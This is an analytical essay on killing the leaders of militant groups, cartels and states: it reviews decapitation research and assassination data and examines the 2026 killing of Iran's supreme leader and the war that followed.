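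Killing a leader is less likely to make a group more brutal if he was not restraining its members. Max Abrahms made such an exception for Islamic State, which he called "maximally extreme", in Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022). An attacker therefore needs to know what a leader does for the group as well as where he is. AI that sifts phone records and video may be much better at finding the leader than at judging whether his deputies would be more brutal.

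Blair, Horowitz and Potter's *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (2022) found that alliances between militant groups were more likely to end after one group lost its leader, especially if that leader was its founder. In Price's data, groups with allies were up to 52 percent less likely to end than groups without them. Broken alliances might therefore be one reason groups decline years after a leader's death.

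### Why the studies reach different answers

The studies measure different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Evidence | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Collapse within two years | Removing leaders was ineffective |
| Price | 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Risk of ending each year | 3.6 to 6.7 times as high after losing a leader |
| Johnston | 118 attempts, 1975–2003 | End of the war in the same year | Government victory 32 points more likely |
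| Rigterink | 137 strikes aimed at leaders, 2004–2015 | Attacks in the next six months | 48 to 70 percent more in three of the months |
| Abrahms and Mierau | Strikes in two regions | Choice of targets | More attacks on civilians |

One possible sequence fits most of these results. A group loses its leader, and its fighters attack whomever they like for several months. The attacks lose the group its public support and some of its allies, and it breaks up years later. But each result comes from a different set of groups, so this sequence is only a guess. It also doesn't fit the government victories that Johnston found in the same year a group lost its leader. Those happened too quickly, and the governments may have been fighting weaker or more centralized rebellions.

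A government can also kill each replacement. Islamic State lost four successive leaders between October 2019 and the middle of 2023 and named a new one each time. Before the first of those deaths, Jordan examined 198 attempts against the group's leaders and predicted, in the conclusion of *Leadership Decapitation* (Stanford University Press), that such attacks would not significantly weaken it. Islamic State survived, but it had already lost its territory in Iraq and Syria to armies on the ground, and its later leaders had far less to command.

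The effects of repeated strikes matter for judging AI-enabled targeting because its main promise is to find many people quickly. A study that compares strikes that killed their target with strikes that missed mostly measures the effect of removing one leader. It cannot show what would happen if an attacker killed 50 commanders in a month. Losses on that scale might leave a group unable to organize an attack, or without anyone who could order a ceasefire.

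### Mexico's cartels and the death of El Mencho

Drug cartels are a harder case for supporters of leadership strikes. Price himself acknowledges research that found killing leaders ineffective against cartels, but argues that terrorist groups depend more on their leaders because values hold the groups together. A cartel's business is still worth billions of dollars after its boss dies, so someone always wants his job. Competing successors cannot settle their dispute in court, and rivals may see a chance to take the cartel's smuggling routes.

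The Mexican government made cartel bosses a priority target after 2006. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) compared places where the government had removed leaders with similar places where it had not. Killings linked to the drug trade rose, mostly in the first six months after a removal, and homicides among the general population rose for longer. The economists Jason Lindo and María Padilla-Romo also found large and lasting increases in the homicide rate where the authorities had captured a kingpin, and smaller increases elsewhere in his organization's territory.

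On February 22, 2026, Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Within hours, his men were burning vehicles and blocking highways in much of the country, and they killed about two dozen members of the National Guard. The attacks were retaliation against the state, not yet a fight over the succession. They showed that the cartel could still coordinate its members across many states on the day its leader died.

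A war over succession can take longer to begin. American agents arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the rival Sinaloa Cartel, in July 2024. Fighting between his faction and the sons of another founder, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, broke out in September and killed well over a thousand people in its first year. The violence immediately after El Mencho's death was therefore a poor guide to the total harm from killing him.

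Mexico's experience is a clear reason not to assume that a weaker organization will be less violent. It does not prove that the government should have left these men alone, because a powerful cartel with a secure boss can also murder, extort and corrupt, and a homicide count measures only part of that harm.

### Hezbollah and Hamas

Hezbollah and Hamas are closer to states than most armed groups are. Both have run social services, taken part in elections and controlled territory.

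Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in Beirut on September 27, 2024, and his likely successor, Hashem Safieddine, about a week later. Nasrallah had promised to keep attacking Israel until the war in Gaza ended. Under his deputy, Naim Qassem, Hezbollah dropped that condition and accepted a ceasefire in November. It then stayed out of Israel's war with Iran in June 2025.

This looks like successful compellence, but it is hard to tell how much Nasrallah's death contributed, and he might have had to accept the same terms had he lived. Israel had also blown up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers, killed many of its commanders, bombed its missile stores and invaded southern Lebanon. In December 2024 the fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, cut the group's main supply route from Iran.

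Hezbollah's restraint also ended on March 2, 2026, two days after the strike that killed Khamenei, when it fired rockets and drones at Israel. Israel responded with heavy bombing and a new ground offensive. Hanania's essay, published five days after Hezbollah's attack, called Israel's northern border relatively stable. Israel had already killed two generations of Hezbollah's commanders, including its military chief, Haytham Ali Tabatabai, in November 2025, but the loss of an important ally's leader was still enough to bring the weakened group back into a war.

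Hamas has had to replace its leaders more often than almost any other group. In 2004 Israel killed its founder, Ahmed Yassin, and less than a month later killed his successor in Gaza, Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi. Hamas won the Palestinian parliamentary election in January 2006. By the time of Jordan's 2019 book, Hamas had survived 81 incidents targeting its leaders. She attributes its survival to its bureaucracy, social services and popular support.

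After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Israel killed the group's military chief, Mohammed Deif, and its political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, in July 2024. It killed Haniyeh's successor, Yahya Sinwar, in October 2024. Sinwar's brother Mohammed took over in Gaza, and an Israeli strike killed him in May 2025. The war continued for a year after Yahya Sinwar's death, while a committee led Hamas.

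In September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Qatar where Hamas's negotiators were meeting, but missed them. A month later Hamas accepted a ceasefire and released the last living hostages, though the agreement left the group's weapons to later talks. The narrow escape may have frightened Hamas, but the attack also led the United States to put more pressure on Israel to make a deal.

### How far these findings apply to states

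Price argues that a leadership strike works only if the leader is important to the organization and hard to replace. A dictator may matter more to his state than any militant leader does to his group, but a state's ministries and rules of succession usually make him easier to replace.

States have most of the features that Jordan links to resilience. A state usually has a larger bureaucracy than Hamas and can tax people who do not support it. Age also matters. The Islamic Republic of Iran was 47 years old in 2026, more than twice the age at which Price thinks losing a leader may stop having an effect on a terrorist group. Putting 47 into his formula gives a multiplier of about 0.3, which would mean that killing Iran's leader made the regime less likely to end. That result is too precise to be credible, which is a good reason not to apply the formula to states.

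"Ending" also means something different for a state. Price counts a terrorist group as ended if it goes two years without an attack, but a government can go decades without attacking anyone and still function. An attacker usually wants a state to change its policy or lose a war rather than disappear, and the studies of group survival do not measure those outcomes. Johnston's research on how wars end is more relevant, but the rebels in it were weaker than the governments fighting them.

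The research on control probably applies to states in some cases. A regular army has ranks, courts and secure communications, so a captain is unlikely to start choosing his own targets after the president is killed. The risk is higher when a state relies on allied militias or gives scattered units advance authority to attack. Those forces, which may have ballistic missiles, may behave more like the militants Rigterink studied.

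Holding territory makes a state easier to coerce in some ways and harder in others. A militant leader can hide in the mountains and let his enemies bomb empty villages, but a president has ports, power stations and a population to look after, so his successor has more to lose by fighting on. But territory also gives a state places to build weapons and train replacements, and lets it retaliate on a much larger scale. El Mencho's men could close highways for a day or two, while a state on an important shipping lane may be able to disrupt the world's oil supply for months.

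## What losing a leader does to a state

Despite a state's ministries and succession rules, some military planners have believed that it cannot function for long without its leaders.

### Warden's theory and Pape's objection

John Warden was the US Air Force colonel whose staff in 1990 drafted the first plan for bombing Iraq. In a chapter of Air University's *Battlefield of the Future*, he compares a state to a body, with the government as its brain. His diagram of five rings puts the leadership at the center, surrounded by essentials such as electricity and food, then infrastructure, the population and finally the armed forces. Warden thinks everything in war should aim at changing the leader's mind, because only the leader can agree to the attacker's terms.

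Air power can force a state to give in by making resistance too damaging. If that fails, it can paralyze the state by cutting its leaders off from information and from their subordinates. Warden's example is a drug cartel whose headquarters stops communicating. Its suppliers and street dealers haven't been attacked, but nobody pays or protects them, so they gradually leave for other cartels or other work.

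Warden's plan for Iraq promised "the progressive and systematic collapse of Saddam Hussein's entire war machine", according to a paper from U.S. Space Command, but Saddam stayed in power for another 12 years. According to a military reading list that includes *Airpower Reborn*, a book on Warden's ideas, people exaggerate how strictly he ranked the rings, since he wanted to hit many parts of the enemy's system at once. In his own chapter of the book, though, Warden writes that the center is normally the best place to start.

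Warden's two methods can also interfere with each other. He thought Saddam might have sued for peace on the first morning of the 1991 war if Saddam had understood what the bombing was doing to his country. But it had wrecked Iraq's communications so thoroughly that few damage reports reached him. Warden concluded that an attacker may have to tell the enemy leader how badly he is losing.

The political scientist Robert Pape studied 40 strategic air campaigns between the First World War and 1991 and concluded that bombing coerces mainly through denial, which means convincing the enemy that its military strategy will fail. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), he wrote that attacks on leaders had rarely won political concessions by themselves and that precision weapons had not changed this. In Afghanistan in 2001, a month of bombing aimed at the Taliban's leaders failed to kill Mullah Omar or any other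 top figure. When American aircraft began supporting local ground troops instead, the Taliban's front lines collapsed within days.

Johnston lists three reasons that Pape gave in 1996 for doubting that strikes on leaders work: leaders are hard to find and kill, their deaths change policy less than attackers expect, and nobody can predict who will succeed them. Better surveillance weakens the first reason but not the other two. The American campaigns of 1991, 2001 and 2003 cannot show whether those two are right, because the top leader survived the bombing each time.

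Jacob Stoil, a historian at the US Army War College, thinks Warden could be right about fragile states. Stoil (2026) defines these as states that have an underdeveloped bureaucracy, no organized way to replace a ruler and security forces that feel little loyalty, or that are held together by one charismatic person. He does not count Iran among them. The distinction is sensible, but to use it, an attacker must be able to recognize a fragile state before the strike.

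### From an empty office to a leader in control

A state must take four steps to replace a leader. Someone confirms that he is gone, someone takes temporary charge, the surviving elite settles on a successor, and the successor gains control over his rivals. Each step can benefit a different kind of person.

| Step | A moderate gains if | A hardliner gains if | A security chief gains if |
|---|---|---|---|
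| Vacancy | The strike also killed the leading hardliners | The public wants revenge | Only he has troops and working phones |
| Interim authority | The law gives the job to a civilian deputy | The first decision is how to retaliate | He runs the emergency or the investigation |
| Choice by the elite | Officials want sanctions or bombing to end | Officials fear accusations of treason | Civilian factions cannot agree |
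| Consolidation | Peace brings money he can share out | War gives him a reason to jail rivals | He can put his own men in command |

South Korea went through all four steps after October 1979, when the head of its intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee at dinner. The prime minister, Choi Kyu-hah, became acting president, as the constitution required. But Chun Doo-hwan, the general in charge of military security, ran the murder investigation. Chun used it to arrest the army's chief of staff in December and was president by the following September.

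Egypt's succession followed its rules much more closely. After Islamist soldiers killed President Anwar Sadat in 1981, the speaker of parliament took temporary charge, and Vice President Hosni Mubarak became president eight days later. Mubarak kept the peace treaty with Israel, one of the policies that had most angered the killers. An attacker who expects a new leader to change policy could likewise find that the successor keeps it.

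Written rules do not always decide who takes over. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution gave interim power to the chairman of the Senate, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, became interim president instead. He had probably had time to prepare, since rumors about Karimov's health had been circulating for several weeks. A missile strike comes without such warning, which improves the chances of whoever already commands troops.

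Even a security chief may favor relaxing some policies after a leader dies. After Joseph Stalin died in March 1953, his feared police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, pushed through a large amnesty for prisoners and argued for a softer policy in East Germany. The other Soviet leaders arrested him in June, partly because they thought he would move against them next. An outsider who had picked Beria as the man to negotiate with would have judged some of his policies correctly but overestimated his chances of staying in power.

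A new leader can take years to consolidate power. Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's first successor, lasted about two years before his colleagues forced him out. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in March 2019 but kept much of the real power as head of the Security Council. Tokayev removed him from that post only in January 2022, during mass protests. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that aging leaders' succession arrangements limit the next leader's power for a time. A strike that kills a ruler's old allies along with him could remove that limit at once, which would help a successor who wants to change course or one who wants to rule alone.

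### Dictators who die in bed

Dictators have good reason to leave the succession unclear. An heir can gather supporters and take over early, and rivals may revolt against the choice. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) recounts how Zimbabwe's army overthrew Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to replace him. Without a clear successor, one might expect chaos when such a ruler dies.

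Regimes seldom collapse soon after an autocrat dies in office of natural causes. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. According to the same researchers' Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent. A coup took place in the year of the death in 6 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for other exits.

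Only about ten of the 79 regimes collapsed within a year. New dictatorships replaced 70 percent of the regimes that collapsed, so about three countries became democracies. According to *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), an autocrat's fall can lead to democracy, to a new leader from the same ruling group or to the end of that group's rule. People who talk about removing a regime by killing its leader often overlook the second outcome, which is by far the most common after a natural death.

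Comparing natural deaths with other exits exaggerates how calming a natural death is, because coups and revolts remove rulers whose regimes are already in trouble. Rulers in the study who died in office had held power for 16 years on average, and a ruler who lasts that long has usually kept his supporters happy. When he dies, those supporters have a strong interest in agreeing on a successor, because they could all lose their privileges in a fight.

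A ruler's death from a foreign missile, like one from a heart attack, does not mean that his own officials had turned against him, so most of the survivors may still want to preserve the system. But a missile can also kill other senior officials, such as the defense minister, and a fatal heart attack usually happens in peacetime.

Regimes built around one person are more likely to collapse when that person dies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22 percent of highly personalized dictatorships did so, compared with 6 percent of those with stronger institutions. Still, nearly four in five of the highly personalized dictatorships survived. Recent protests or coups also raised the risk of collapse.

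Scholars disagree about which institutions matter. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz consider the lack of a strong ruling party dangerous. But in *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, which covers autocratic successions from 1946 to 2015, Anne Meng found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful handover and that hereditary succession was extremely rare. She credits constitutional rules for peaceful handovers instead. In *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), Meng argues that a good succession rule has to reduce the threat of a coup, so that the ruler can leave peacefully, and give the chosen successor enough power to take office.

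Tanzania's presidents seldom replace their vice presidents. Meng explains in *Constraining Dictatorship* that this makes the vice president a clear successor. When President John Magufuli died in March 2021, Vice President Samia Suluhu Hassan took the oath two days later. Meng contrasts Tanzania with Guinea, where Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled with very few constraints. The army seized power about a week after he died in 1984.

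Succession rules may partly result from stability, since a secure ruler can tolerate a powerful deputy. The formal model in *Last step to the throne* implies that a fixed order of succession can make conflict between a ruler and his heir more likely, because the ruler has fewer alternatives if he comes to distrust the heir. A rule that names a deputy protects a state against the loss of one person, but it is less useful against an attacker who can also find the deputy.

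### What happened when assassins hit and when they missed

The hit-or-miss comparison that Johnston applied to insurgents came from *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007), a study of national leaders that was published in an economics journal in 2009. The two economists searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts between 1875 and 2004 to kill any country's most powerful political figure. They excluded coups, in which the killer wants to take power, and plots that never led to an attack.

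They found 298 attempts, which killed 59 leaders. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired a gun, set off a bomb or used some other weapon. About a quarter of these succeeded. Guns killed the leader 31 percent of the time and bombs only 7 percent, though bombs killed many more bystanders.

Assassination attempts were more than twice as likely in a country at war, so they were not random, but whether they succeeded often depended on luck. In 1939 bad weather grounded Adolf Hitler's plane, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train, 13 minutes before a bomb went off there. A grenade thrown at Idi Amin in 1976 bounced off his chest and killed several bystanders.

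Jones and Olken tested whether luck decided the outcomes by comparing successful and failed attempts across eight characteristics from the year before the attack, including democracy, war, energy use and the leader's age and time in office. Only population differed noticeably, and one difference in eight could easily be chance. They also adjusted for the type of weapon.

Autocracies whose leader died in an attack were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies by the following year than those whose leader survived one. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 2 to 24 points. Killing the leader of a democracy made no detectable difference to its institutions. Over the next 20 years, countries whose autocrat had died also replaced later leaders by lawful means 19 percentage points more often.

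Ten years after the attack, countries that had lost their autocrat were still 19 percentage points more likely to be democracies, but after 20 years the difference had almost disappeared. A new democracy can also collapse early, as the Dominican Republic's did. Gunmen killed its dictator, Rafael Trujillo, in 1961, and voters chose a president in a free election the following year. The army overthrew him after seven months in office, and by 1965 the country was in a civil war that led the United States to invade.

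Only about 37 of the leaders killed were autocrats, so the 13 points amount to roughly five additional moves to democracy in 130 years. That makes the result interesting, but a few unusual cases could change it a good deal.

The effect of a leader's death on a war depended on how large the war already was. A war that had killed more than 1,000 people in battle was 25 percentage points less likely to continue after the leader died than after he survived. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 12 by one statistical test and one time in eight by another. The effect is also weaker in the data after 1945, when there were few large wars to compare.

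By contrast, smaller conflicts, with 25 to 999 battle deaths a year, were 33 percentage points more likely to intensify if the leader died. This result covers only the period since 1946, and its strength also depends on the test: a difference this large would arise by chance one time in 20 under one test and one time in eight under another. Neither war result is strong enough to base a policy on, but together they are a good reason to distrust any claim that killing leaders always shortens wars or always widens them.

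Like Johnston, Jones and Olken also compared hits and misses with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader. Most of the change came from hits. Failed attempts on autocrats lowered the chance of democracy by about one point, which could be random variation. Using round numbers, a government that succeeds a quarter of the time would therefore raise the average chance of democracy by only about 2.5 points per attempt:

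0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 1 = 2.5

If better targeting raised the success rate to 75 percent, the same calculation would give 9.5 points. This is the most optimistic estimate that supporters of leadership strikes could draw from the study, and it holds only if killing a leader with a foreign missile has the same effect as a shooting by a gunman in a crowd.

### Whether a foreign strike would do the same

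Most of the killers in the study were the leaders' fellow citizens. The study does not include Hafizullah Amin, the Afghan ruler whom Soviet special forces shot in his palace in December 1979, although his death is one of the clearest cases of a foreign army killing a head of state. The Soviet Union had a replacement ready, Babrak Karmal, and then fought for nine years to keep his government in power.

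A local assassin may have sympathizers who can use the opening he creates, whereas a foreign air force may have no such allies on the ground. Sometimes the assassin comes from the palace guard, and his attack reveals that the regime has lost the loyalty of some of its own people. A foreign attack, by contrast, can discredit the regime's domestic opponents by making them appear to side with the people bombing the capital.

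The hit-or-miss method also leaves out one of the main dangers of a foreign strike, which is that a missile aimed at a president may start a war even if he survives. Jones and Olken found that a leader's death or survival made no clear difference to whether a new war began. Taken literally, they write, this suggests that the First World War might have begun even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914. But their finding doesn't rule out the danger of the attempt itself, because comparing hits with misses cannot detect harm that both cause.

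Jones and Olken found that in countries at peace, war was about eight percentage points more likely after a failed assassination attempt than in quiet years. It was six points more likely after a successful one, although that figure could easily be due to chance. They point out that the attempt may have been the first act of the war rather than its cause, as when the United States tried to kill Saddam Hussein just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

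Unlike a lone gunman, a foreign state can offer to stop bombing or lift sanctions if the new leader cooperates. That could make a killing by a foreign state more useful for changing policy, even if it is less likely to produce a democracy. On balance, 13 points looks like an optimistic guess for foreign strikes.

A closer equivalent is when one state removes another's government and usually helps choose the next one. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten's *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) examined 70 such cases from the 20th century. It found that sponsoring elections produced democracy mainly in countries that were already fairly rich and socially homogeneous and had some experience of representative government, such as West Germany and Japan after 1945.

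Downes extended the research to about 120 cases since 1816 in his 2021 book *Catastrophic Success*. He found that regime change raised the risk of civil war and the chance that the new leader would lose power violently. The old army may fall apart, leaving thousands of unpaid men with weapons. The new leader must also please both the foreign government that put him in office and the people he governs, and doing what one wants often angers the other.

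Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke concluded in a 2016 article that, for the same reason, relations between the two states seldom improve. In Congo, for example, Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko in 1997. Many Congolese saw Kabila as a foreign puppet, so in 1998 he ordered the Rwandan troops to leave, and both countries went to war against him.

States tend to intervene in countries that are already unstable, so some of these civil wars might have happened anyway. A leadership strike also differs from most of these cases because the attacker may have no successor in mind. Such an attacker avoids having to defend an unpopular client but has no say in who takes over. In Venezuela the United States limited both problems by leaving the vice president and the army in place.

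### Whether the successor can end the war

A successor may find it easier to end a war than his predecessor would have. He did not start the war, so he can blame his predecessor for it, and he may not face the punishment that makes a losing leader gamble on one more offensive. James Fearon and David Laitin, whose unpublished work Johnston quotes, studied a random set of civil wars and thought that changes of leader had independently helped to end some of them. They acknowledged that this is hard to prove, because the war is generally about changing the other side's leader.

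Some of the best examples of peace following a leader's death did not involve a foreign strike. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the new Soviet leadership decided to seek an end to the Korean War, and the armistice followed in July. In Congo, a bodyguard shot and killed Laurent Kabila in January 2001. His son Joseph took over, revived a peace process that his father had obstructed, and signed agreements with Rwanda, Uganda and the main rebel groups by the end of 2002. Joseph Kabila had foreign support, his enemies were tired of an expensive war, and his army and government were still largely intact.

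A successor who wants peace can do little to secure it if his commanders ignore him. Suppose a ceasefire will hold only if five commanders all obey, and each decides independently. If each has a 90 percent chance of obeying the old leader, the ceasefire has a 59 percent chance of holding. If each has only a 70 percent chance of obeying the new one, that falls to 17 percent. Even if the successor were twice as eager for peace as the old leader, he could still be a worse partner for a deal.

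A successor may also need to fight to gain authority. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write that a future Russian leader might reverse course in Ukraine in return for sanctions relief, or might stir up nationalism to strengthen his position. A successor with a military reputation can probably reverse course more safely, because rivals will find it harder to call him weak.

Pape expects the second outcome when a foreign enemy kills the leader. In a newspaper article published just after Khamenei's death, he argued that such a killing turns the leader into a martyr and obliges his successor to show "resolve, not flexibility". His main example is Russia's killing of the Chechen president Dudayev in April 1996. The king of Morocco, acting as a mediator, got Dudayev to talk on a satellite phone, and Russian aircraft followed the signal and killed him with two missiles. Pape writes that power then shifted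 to commanders less interested in negotiating, and that the killing fueled years of war.

Dudayev's death did not prevent peace talks or save Russia from defeat. His successor, Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, went to Moscow and signed a ceasefire in May, five weeks after the killing, but it soon broke down. In August the Chechens retook their capital, Grozny, and Russia agreed to withdraw its troops. The first Chechen war therefore ended about four months after Dudayev died, on terms close to what he had been fighting for.

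The more serious failure of authority came later, under Aslan Maskhadov, the commander who had negotiated the Russian withdrawal. He won the Chechen presidency in January 1997 and wanted workable relations with Moscow, but he could not disarm the warlords who had fought beside him. In August 1999 one of them, Shamil Basayev, led an invasion of the neighboring Russian region of Dagestan, and Russia soon sent its army back into Chechnya. The missile fired three years earlier cannot by itself explain this, because the war had created powerful commanders and wrecked the economy that might have given their men other work. But although Maskhadov was willing to talk, Russia could not rely much on his promises because he could not make others keep them.

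An attacker that wants a settlement can make the successor's job easier. It can leave him the phones and staff he needs to order a ceasefire, stop killing the people who would have to carry it out, and offer a concession he can present at home as his own achievement. These measures all conflict with Warden's advice to hit as much of the enemy's system as possible at the same time.

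## The killing of Iran's leaders in 2026 and what followed

Iran is the hardest test so far of what leadership strikes do to a state. Unlike Venezuela, it lost hundreds of officials during a large bombing campaign, and it could use missiles and a shipping lane to respond. By December 2026, the war had also lasted long enough to check the forecasts people made on its first day.

### What the June 2025 killings deterred

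On June 13, 2025, in the opening hours of a 12-day war, Israel killed several of Iran's top commanders. Besides Hajizadeh, they included Hossein Salami, who led the Revolutionary Guards, and Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of the armed forces. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet in Oman two days later. Iran quickly appointed replacements and fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. Iran then fired at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire began on June 24.

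Iran did not fire missiles at Israel or at American bases again until February 28, 2026. This restraint is weak evidence that the killings deterred Iran. Its earlier missile attacks on Israel, in April and October 2024, had both been reprisals for the deaths of Iranian commanders or allied leaders, and it had less to avenge in the eight months after the June ceasefire.

The killings did not produce the nuclear policy Washington wanted either. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July 2025, and Williams writes that Khamenei held to "zero compromise" with the United States.

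The effect on Iran's internal politics was more mixed. According to the columnist Fahs, criticism of the government's performance in the war pushed it to promote Ali Larijani, a moderate conservative, to secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. Larijani had run Iran's nuclear negotiations until 2007, when he resigned over disagreements with President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. INSS's *Changes in Iran’s Supreme National Security Council* (2025) describes him as a pragmatist who accepted that the republic's ideology had to adapt to circumstances. Military defeat had apparently helped the kind of official an attacker might hope to negotiate with.

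Middle East Forum's *Iran Revamps Security Council, Signaling Survival Mode After Israeli Assault* noted that it was unclear at the time whether the government was preparing to make concessions or to survive another attack. *Strengthening regime resilience* (2025), from the Dutch institute Clingendael, argued that it was mainly preparing to survive. It interpreted Larijani's appointment and the Defense Council that Iran created in August 2025 as a deliberate effort to build a leadership that could function without Khamenei.

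The June killings therefore seem to have prepared Iran for the loss of its leader more than they changed its policy. They also failed to deter retaliation. The officers who fired missiles on February 28 knew that Hajizadeh had died eight months earlier while running the same missile force.

### Eight days without a supreme leader

Accounts differ on whether diplomacy was still under way when the attack came. The Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that negotiations had broken off, while Williams says efforts to avert a war were continuing that morning. American aims were also unclear. *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (Rajan, 2026) describes an administration that shifted between stopping Iran's nuclear work, destroying its missiles and "liberating" its people. Khamenei could have met the first demand or even the second, but no concession would have satisfied an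 attacker who wanted to remove his government.

The opening strikes killed much of the military leadership along with him. Axios' *Iranian state media confirms Supreme Leader Khamenei is dead* names among the dead the defense minister, the head of military intelligence, Khamenei's security adviser Ali Shamkhani and the commander of the Guards, Mohammad Pakpour. Pakpour had held the job only since Salami's death, so Israel had killed two commanders of the Guards in less than nine months.

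Iran's rule for replacing its leader worked. An interim council took over the next day, while the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, considered candidates. Israel bombed the Assembly's building in Qom, but this did not stop the clerics, who were meeting online. On March 8 they announced that they had chosen Mojtaba Khamenei, the dead leader's son, who had never held an official government position.

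The attackers had no consistent plan for the succession. Trump told The New York Times that he had "three very good choices" to run Iran, but later said the strikes had "knocked out most of the candidates", according to an article from Bocconi University. The article gives one possible reason: the attackers wanted to weaken Iran no matter who led it. The bombing in Qom would fit that explanation, since it did nothing to help a moderate win the vote.

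The killings continued after Mojtaba's selection. Larijani, the most senior civilian to survive the first day, died in mid-March. In late March, Israel announced that it had killed the naval commander of the Guards. By then, its count of other dead officials had passed 250.

### From ceasefire to stalemate

Most of the dates in this table come from Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
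|---|---|
| February 28 | Iran fires missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region |
| March 2 | Hezbollah joins the war |
| March 3 | The Guards' navy declares full control of the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Persian Gulf oil |
| March 28 | Yemen's Houthi movement fires missiles at Israel |
| April 8 | Iran and the United States agree to a two-week ceasefire |
| April 12 | Trump announces a naval blockade after talks in Pakistan fail |
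| June 18 | The two governments sign a memorandum that gives them 60 days to reach a final deal |
| June 26–28 | The United States bombs Iran over an alleged drone attack on a ship, and Iran fires at American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain |
| July 8 | The United States strikes 80 targets, Iran attacks bases again, and Trump says the ceasefire "is over" |
| July 18 | Iran says it has stopped carrying out the memorandum |
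| August 17 | The 60 days end without a deal |

The June memorandum came closest to ending the war. The American blockade ended, the strait reopened, and the Iranian currency gained more than 15 percent against the dollar within days, according to Foreign Policy. But at the start of July, negotiators in Doha were again discussing shipping, which they had supposedly settled two weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran wanted international recognition of its control over the strait and planned to charge ships tolls from mid-August. The talks made no progress on nuclear issues. A week later, the United States carried out a second round of strikes in response to Iranian attacks on commercial ships (ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026)).

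In early December the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in March, and the United States was again blockading Iran's ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The war had killed 23 Americans by late November (The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026)). The Senate had voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to limit Trump's war powers.

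The strait was closed again too. Ali Azmaei, the new commander of the Guards' navy, said traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 vessels a month before the war to five or six a day (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). That would be a drop of about 95 percent. Azmaei has reason to exaggerate, but the United States has spent much of the year trying to reopen the strait, so the disruption is severe.

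Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) describes an interim deal that Qatar has proposed. The United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen Iranian assets, and Iran would let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman, and nuclear talks would follow. Washington objects to the Oman arrangement. Iran was still studying the proposal in early December, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on December 5 that some of the two sides' demands overlapped.

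### Paralysis, collapse and revolt

DePetris wrote in March that Israeli defense officials were confident that killing enough senior leaders would make Iran's command structure collapse. Their reasoning was close to Warden's idea of paralyzing a state by striking its center. But Iran fired back on the day Khamenei died. Alex Plitsas, a former American counterterrorism official, told the Atlantic Council that this first response looked rational and that either a designated successor or senior officers must have directed it. Five weeks later, Iranian forces were still able to shoot down an American F-15E.

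Delegating authority in advance helped the Guards keep fighting. Modern Diplomacy's *Impunity for the IRGC, Bombs for Tehran* (2026) explains that Khamenei's death triggered their "mosaic defense", which passes decisions about strategy and targets to regional commanders. Iran might still have fought better under its old commanders. Counting the missiles Iran fired would not settle this, because the bombing also destroyed launchers and stockpiles.

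Those regional commanders seem to have mostly obeyed the order to stop when the ceasefire began, since Xinhua's timeline lists no Iranian missile attack between April 8 and June 7. The attacks on shipping are harder to interpret. The alleged drone attack that led to the American strikes of June 26 came a week after Iran signed the memorandum. Tehran may have ordered it to put pressure on the negotiators, or a local commander who disliked the deal may have carried it out without orders.

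The evidence of paralysis is stronger for the civilian government. Around May, a news outlet tied to the Supreme National Security Council openly described weaknesses in how the country was run. Middle East Forum's *Iran’s Internal Paralysis Raises Risks for Trump’s Negotiations* describes this as a possible sign that military officials considered the civilian leadership too fragmented and indecisive for wartime. If so, the strikes had weakened the civilian government, which handles negotiations, more than the military.

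The regime's collapse was a declared goal of the operation. Trump claimed on the first day that members of the Guards were already asking for immunity. Danny Citrinowicz, who once headed the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence's research division, told the Atlantic Council that predictions of collapse were probably premature because the Guards had an immense stake in the existing order. By the end of March, senior Israeli officials considered the regime battered but stable and thought it felt triumphant, and the same government was still in place in December.

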